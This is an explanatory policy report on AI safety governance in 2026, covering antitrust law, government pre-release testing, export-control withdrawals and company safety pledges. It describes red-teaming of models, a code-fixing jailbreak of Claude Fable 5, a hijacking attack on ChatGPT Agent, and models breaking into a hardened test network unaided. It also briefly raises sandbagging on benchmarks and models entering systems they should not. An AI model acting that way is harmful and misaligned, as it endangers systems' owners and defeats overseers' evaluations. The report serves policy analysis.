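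The case closest to the questions AI raises is about diesel cars. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on exhaust cleaning rather than prices. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should run before a refill. This assured each of them that the others would not compete to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank.

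The US Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, when it sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Both cases are relevant to AI because rivals who agree on a common safety standard may also be agreeing not to exceed it. Competition law can obstruct an agreement to slow AI development, but it can also protect safety by prohibiting agreements to hold back safety measures.

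### From sharing a flaw to slowing down

Felstead lists forms of cooperation ranging from exchanging accident reports to pausing development together. The legal risk rises as companies move from sharing technical facts to jointly deciding what to sell and when.

Telling a rival about a vulnerability carries little antitrust risk. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not impede legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. A description of a jailbreak contains no pricing information, though a warning about an unreleased model can reveal product plans. Testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, should also be fairly low-risk if each company decides for itself how to respond to the results.

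A common testing standard is riskier, although courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards. The risk depends on who writes the standard and what happens to a product that fails. In 1980 manufacturers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that a private safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. In 1988 the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of these manufacturers. The AI equivalent might be a test so expensive that only the richest developers could afford to pass it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines favour standards that anyone can help write, that companies are free to ignore, and that outsiders can use on fair terms.

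Suppose five developers agree never to release a model that fails a certain biosecurity test. Each has given up its freedom to sell a product, and customers cannot turn to a rival that judges the risk differently. The developers could argue that the refusal is a necessary part of a useful standard, which might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Their legal risk would be lower if each published its own release policy and applied it independently. If they also persuaded cloud providers to refuse computing power to a sixth developer that failed the test, they would risk a claim of illegal boycott.

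Among the ways rivals might cooperate on safety, an agreement to slow down is the most exposed to competition law. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a careful version. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work until they had suitable safeguards. In one variant developers make a formal agreement to do this, and in another the law requires it. Competition law treats the two differently, because companies that obey a legal order to pause have not conspired with one another. A court might hesitate to call the formal agreement illegal per se, since judges have little experience of agreements to slow research for safety. But *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would remain a serious obstacle, because the Supreme Court refused in that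 case to accept public safety as a justification for restraining competition.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He proposed stricter safety requirements for more capable models, including audits and tests of how the models work internally, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably that day.

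Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, their central claim is that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also present the case as a defence of safety, which they say should not depend on private agreements between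 powerful companies.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, writing that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but that the work need not wait for an exemption or legislation. Both can be right, because developers can share flaws and compare tests under existing law, but an agreement about pace probably needs special protection.

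On the facts in the Associated Press report, the suit looks weak. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007, in a case about telephone companies, that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement and not just similar behaviour. Four leaders praising an idea on the same day shows that they hold similar views, but not that they committed to a timetable. The First Amendment and antitrust precedent also give companies wide freedom to lobby the government together, and the July statement called for government support. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers received less than they otherwise would have. Private emails or meeting notes could strengthen their case if the judge lets them demand documents.

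As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported. Even an unsuccessful suit would be expensive to fight, and companies that lose antitrust cases normally pay three times the damages. These costs help explain why developers want legal protection before they discuss the pace of their work.

### What the government could permit

The request for a waiver met suspicion in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Speaking for himself, he worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while an exemption let the established companies work together. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow one, but Law360's *Trump Admin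 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies seeking a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed structured safety talks instead.

Antitrust specialists were calmer but mostly opposed an exemption as well. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of them and published their anonymous answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most thought courts could handle safety cooperation under existing law, with some guidance from the agencies. One said industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber did not say how many people answered, so the answers are more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

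General guidance would be the mildest remedy. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were writing new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the new guidelines, the agencies could state that companies may exchange jailbreaks and test methods but should keep release dates and customer lists to themselves. Several of the Chamber's experts wanted the agencies to restore "safety zones", where companies could expect no challenge. The main zone in the old guidelines covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, so the leading AI developers would probably have been too big for it. Loose wording would tempt companies to label commercial planning as safety work. Guidance also does not bind judges or private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the September lawsuit.

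A company can get a more specific answer by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge the company's plan. In 2014 the department cleared a platform for sharing information about cyber threats in this way. The process can take months, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised answers within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Letters would suit a joint testing programme or the Standards Authority's draft rules. However, applicants may describe their plans in flattering terms and later stray from them, or officials may favour companies with political friends. One of the Chamber's experts argued, citing the engineers' case, that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. If so, a letter could reassure companies that share information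 about flaws, but it could not make a slowdown lawful.

Congress could go further by passing an antitrust exemption, which would also stop private suits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a possible model. It let companies exchange technical signs of an attack, and ways to defend against one, without breaking antitrust law. It did not protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges about future competitive plans. The act had an expiry date and lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. An AI version could add findings about dangerous biological capabilities, which a cybersecurity law does not obviously cover.

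*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill. A loose definition of "safety" in such a law could also protect joint refusals to serve customers suspected of distilling the companies' models. Congress could limit this abuse by reducing penalties instead of removing liability. Since 1984 it has required courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government pay single instead of triple damages if they lose.

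A government-convened agreement could allow the most cooperation between rivals, perhaps even a joint pause in AI development. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep transcripts, and an agreement lasts at most five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

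Officials would have to treat the pace of AI development as a matter of national defence. They might be able to argue this for models that can carry out cyberattacks, but Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI and wants American developers to stay ahead of China. Officials could also abuse the arrangement by inviting only the companies they liked, or by using the talks to extract promises that Congress had never authorised. Government supervision would make a secret cartel less likely, but it would not guarantee that smaller developers or the public had a say.

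None of these American measures would bind the European Commission, which can act against an agreement made in California if it affects customers in Europe. Developers can ask the Commission for informal guidance on new legal questions, but they may find it hard to win approval for a slowdown. The current European view is that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The article also reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

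## Voluntary red-teaming agreements with governments

A pre-release testing agreement is a voluntary contract that gives a government body access to a model before its public release. These agreements raise fewer antitrust problems than cooperation between rivals, because each developer deals with the government separately. CAISI and UK AISI can test models under these agreements but cannot block a model's release. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI restricted the first release of another model at the government's request. Critics now say that the United States licenses frontier models without a law authorizing it.

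### From contract to report

OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI and its predecessor test their models before release since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The agreements allow joint research and testing before and after release. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to hold a model back until testing is finished, and no penalty for a developer that leaves.

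Developers still have reasons to sign these agreements. Government testers can use classified knowledge that most company staff are not allowed to see, such as information about nuclear weapons or the methods of foreign hackers. A developer that hopes to sell to the government also has reason to stay on good terms with it.

Once the contract is in place, the developer gives the testers access to the model. Customers use a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, often with separate filters that block harmful answers. If that version doesn't write an attack program when asked, testers can't tell whether it can't or is only refusing. Developers therefore often give CAISI a version with reduced safeguards or none. Tests of that version indicate what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. To learn how well the safeguards work, testers try to trick the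 version that customers will get. A model without safeguards would be valuable to a thief, so access has to be secure, and the American agreements support testing on classified systems.

The tests vary with the danger being assessed. For biological weapons, testers may ask the model expert questions. To test hacking ability, they may place it in a simulated network and tell it to break in. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. CAISI's early May count of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because it may include tests done after a model's release and because NIST did not say how many evaluations led a developer to change or delay a model.

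The testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Voluntary testing works well in a case like this, where the flaw is embarrassing and easy to fix. A finding that a model is too good at hacking is harder to act on, because the company may have to weaken or withhold something it wants to sell.

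The last step is deciding whether to publish the results. UK AISI publishes some of its results, but CAISI has stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public.

### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI's most striking published result so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated cyberattack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, called cyber ranges, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

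The hardest of these is Zero Energy. Its designers did not plant a weakness for the attacker to find, although hacking exercises often include one. They gave the network stronger controls, worked through the threats it might face and reviewed its design for security, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. To break in, a model has to find a route the designers did not intend.

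The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) relayed that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

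The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model can find its way through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that it could get into one from outside while defenders were looking for it. It provides almost no evidence of what a customer could do with the public version, which has its safeguards on.

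The test is also an outside check on OpenAI's own rating of Astra. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. UK AISI's result supports that caution. Without the test, outsiders would have had to take OpenAI's word, and a company has commercial reasons both to play down a danger and to advertise a capability.

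UK AISI reported the result on 1 December, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already publicly available, so the report could not have informed the decision to release it. The report was most immediately useful to defenders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) says that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. UK AISI expects to test other developers' frontier models, but readers cannot yet compare OpenAI's results on Zero Energy with those of Anthropic or Google.

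### The order of 2 June

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos also prompted a new American scheme. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models.

Suppose Google is developing a model that seems unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the order, Google could ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials would measure the model's hacking ability on classified benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, would decide whether it qualified after consulting other officials. If it did, Google could give the government access for up to 30 days. After that, Google could share the model with "trusted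 partners" chosen jointly with the government.

This early access is central to the government's security case. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. A bank or power company that has the model a few weeks early can look for flaws in its own systems and fix them before criminals start looking. The Zero Energy result makes this argument stronger than it was in June, because almost anyone can afford an attack that costs $50 in computing.

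The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' privileged access may last, so a covered model could in principle stay with them indefinitely. The order also includes a clause, routine in executive orders, that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials took 45 days.

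The scheme is narrower than CAISI's work in one respect, because its benchmarks measure only hacking ability. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The scheme also gives CAISI a minor role. In May the Commerce Department described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. A month later the order gave the key decision to the NSA and did not name CAISI, although CAISI's parent agency is among those that officials must consult.

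The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security notes that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting Congress to pass a new one.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, warns that developers that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources early or becoming trusted partners. Such commercial incentives are common in voluntary schemes and do not by themselves make a scheme compulsory.

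### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Brennan Center (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5 and has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter directing it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

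The directive relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under American rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company cut off every customer to make sure it complied. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

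Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak.

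Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its own evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The government's worry was reasonable in principle. Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and a jailbreak that removed them completely would have given those abilities to anyone with an account. Anthropic replied that no tester had found such a jailbreak, and that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly every new model from any developer.

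The report apparently came from Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Amazon and Anthropic share a private channel for such warnings as members of the Frontier Model Forum. A company that learns of a jailbreak through that channel can fix its model quietly. If the government learns of it first, the model may be unavailable for weeks, which gives developers a new reason to worry about what their rivals find.

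In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic voluntarily worked with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations to red-team the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. This testing did not protect Anthropic from the directive. Testers can find jailbreaks but cannot prove that none remain, and officials who learn of a new one are not bound by earlier results. The directive, read literally, also barred UK AISI's foreign staff from using a model that the institute had just helped to test.

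*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the length of the shutdown at 19 days. Customers such as hospitals and banks learned that a government decision could cut them off from an important supplier without warning.

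The government skipped the middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which helps to explain why the episode alarmed people who favour regulation. It went from cooperative testing to a worldwide shutdown with no public warning, fine or deadline for repairs in between. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

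### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Anthropic's two models were still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to widen access as fast as it could. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) went further, describing the partners as entities the government had vetted. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. De Mooy estimated in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access, and noted that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

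No law required OpenAI to agree, but the company had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that this turned later requests into implied threats. That is a reasonable inference about the pressure on OpenAI, but it doesn't prove why the company agreed. OpenAI may also have partly agreed with the request, since one of its executives had told Politico earlier that month that the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems.

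The release also followed much of the order's plan, with trusted partners getting access before the public. It came five weeks before officials finished writing the framework.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

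Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's release, as Allen explains on the group's website in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group asked for the text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and papers on the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Its list, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". For that document the government claimed the exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged government communications. The government refused despite an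 agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Keeping the tests secret is defensible, because a developer that knew the benchmark questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape the "covered" label, and a detailed hacking test could help hackers. But officials could publish the rules without revealing the tests. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published the strength of encryption that triggers export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that lead to review, a time limit after which the developer may release the model, and the criteria for choosing partners. Developers would also get written reasons and an appeal, and the public would get yearly statistics.

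Secrecy affects some companies more than others. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed the framework for selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, then asked the White House to publish the framework.

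Few small developers can build a covered model, so the direct burden on them may be light for now. The choice of trusted partners could affect many more firms, because a security company with a month's early access to the best model for finding software flaws has a large advantage over a competitor without it. Just Security cites advice from the law firm A&O Shearman that companies should approach the relevant agencies "proactively" in the hope of being chosen. Large companies with lobbyists in Washington will find that easier than start-ups will.

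The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A staged release makes little sense for them, because neither the developer nor the government can limit who has a model once it is published. The most advanced Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, are open, and their developers are unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. The delay therefore slows American companies that cooperate, and it helps defenders only until an open model of similar ability appears.

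It is also unclear whether the framework lets American developers show covered models to other governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. UK AISI depends on such access. If the framework forbids it, the institute could lose pre-release access to the most capable models, even if British policy and the developers' willingness to cooperate stay the same.

### Licensing without a licence

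Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, makes the fullest case that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. He argues that although no single step amounts to licensing, the executive branch now decides in practice what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He fears that a president could use this power to favour companies in which he had invested, or to give one political party early access before an election. He also cites the administration's legal fight with Anthropic, which began in February and includes an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Yet Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

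People with different politics share the fear of abuse. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions would become a political tool for whoever held office next. It preferred a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would agree to give CAISI access to models with important new capabilities a few weeks before release. The proposal needed no new legal authority. But the government used existing powers in June, so a scheme that adds none would not have prevented the withdrawal.

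The administration's actions are consistent with the order's disclaimer, which covers only the section on frontier models. Another clause preserves the powers that government departments already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of these, export controls. The government could therefore truthfully say that it had created no licensing requirement, even though export controls had a similar effect on one company.

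An ordinary licensing law forbids a company to sell its product until an agency approves it, and the company can usually read the standard, expect a decision and appeal against a refusal. American developers face no such general ban, but in June Anthropic and OpenAI were in practice close to needing a licence, and they had none of these protections. This is worse for developers than a well-designed licensing law, and probably worse for the public too, because nobody can check whether officials acted on evidence.

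It is less certain how far this has become a system, because the public evidence comes mainly from two episodes within four weeks, both before officials had finished the framework. If later developers also waited for permission, the critics are right that an emergency measure has become routine, but the secrecy makes this hard to establish. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. This would address much of the complaint about June while recognizing that the government may sometimes need to act quickly.

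### CAISI's independence

The dispute also affects CAISI, whose tests are more useful if developers and the public believe that politics does not influence the results. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News reported that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

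The centre's staff have also moved closer to the White House. The administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials there to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Critics worry that the centre might soften or suppress findings inconvenient for the president or the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring it more attention and money, which it needs. OpenAI has called for more support for the centre.

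UK AISI is part of a ministry, so it is not independent of government either, but it publishes enough for outside experts to criticise its methods, including the setup error in its Zero Energy test. CAISI's reports once allowed some of the same scrutiny. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing them. Members of Congress began asking about the centre's silence in August, and in November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about it.

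## Company pledges, outside audits and the record of compliance

Now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research, Americans depend more on what developers disclose about themselves and on the few outsiders to whom developers give access. Leading developers made large sets of safety promises at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. By the end of 2024, the average company had published evidence of keeping about half of its 2023 promises. The latest set includes outside audits, which could tell the public much more if auditors get enough access and are free to report what they find.

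### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who found flaws, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The companies also promised to help people identify AI-generated sound and images, report on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

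The wording gave companies plenty of discretion. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, which excluded GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than each company's own best. Another passage committed companies "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, but set no test for whether they had done so.

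*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Only Google and Inflection passed the question about trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

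The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Membership may have helped, but the members are also among the richest developers and can afford more staff to write safety documents. The researchers suspect that the first companies to sign did well because their business practices already fitted the commitments. If so, those companies were partly pledging to do what they already did. The study has no scores from before the pledge, so it can't show whether the researchers are right.

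Companies did best where disclosure also helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, but 11 had published nothing that satisfied any of the three questions about protecting model weights, and the average score on that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which does not match its own company scores.) The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements. The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed most of those questions automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84%.

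A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences from thieves. However, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, which seems unlikely to help a thief. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In 2024 MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet their commitments. It too found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or reporting to the public.

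### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. The signatories came from Asia, Europe and the Middle East as well as North America, and included China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company chose its own level and would judge for itself whether a model had reached it.

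In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published by then, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 documents would have reached only 52%. The low scores suggest that a company could keep its promise to publish a framework and still have a weak one. They are not evidence of broken promises, because the criteria go beyond what the companies had promised in Seoul.

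In March 2025 Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public, but it published the model's safety information only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was fulfilling them. The commitments called for public transparency but did not explicitly require it before a release, and no one had the job of settling the dispute.

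### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. Trump published it that day under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed a pledge in 2023, did not sign this one.

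Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company is to adopt controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Its staff must have enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems they should not. An outside auditor is to assess the company, and a committee of independent board members is to review its progress. The emphasis on hacking by models follows the breach at Hugging Face.

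The September text set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026, Stan reports, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board oversight is softer, as each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

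Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, suit the companies that sign them, and let the public check the results. The deadlines make the pledges more precise, since anyone can tell on 1 January whether a company has said that it hired an auditor. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but the signatories have not yet fully defined these, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The December milestones also don't include publishing the auditor's findings, so a company could meet every deadline without the public learning much more about its models.

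The accord sets no penalty for missing a date. If Meta has no auditor on 1 January, the White House could complain and reporters would certainly ask questions, but the accord provides for nothing else. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a test from political theory, under which accountability requires an independent body that can see what someone does, demand a justification and impose consequences. An auditor might do the first and a board committee the second. Under the accord, only the company's own directors could impose consequences, and they also answer for its profits.

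### What an outside audit can establish

People use the word "audit" for very different exercises, as the Forum complained when it set up its technical committee. The most important difference is what the company lets the outsider see.

| What the outsider sees | What this can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company published what it promised | Whether the documents are accurate and complete |
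| A model, for a limited time | What the model can do and how easily its safeguards fail | How the company uses the model; what newer models can do |
| The company's private safety report | Whether the conclusions follow from the evidence in it | Evidence that the company left out |
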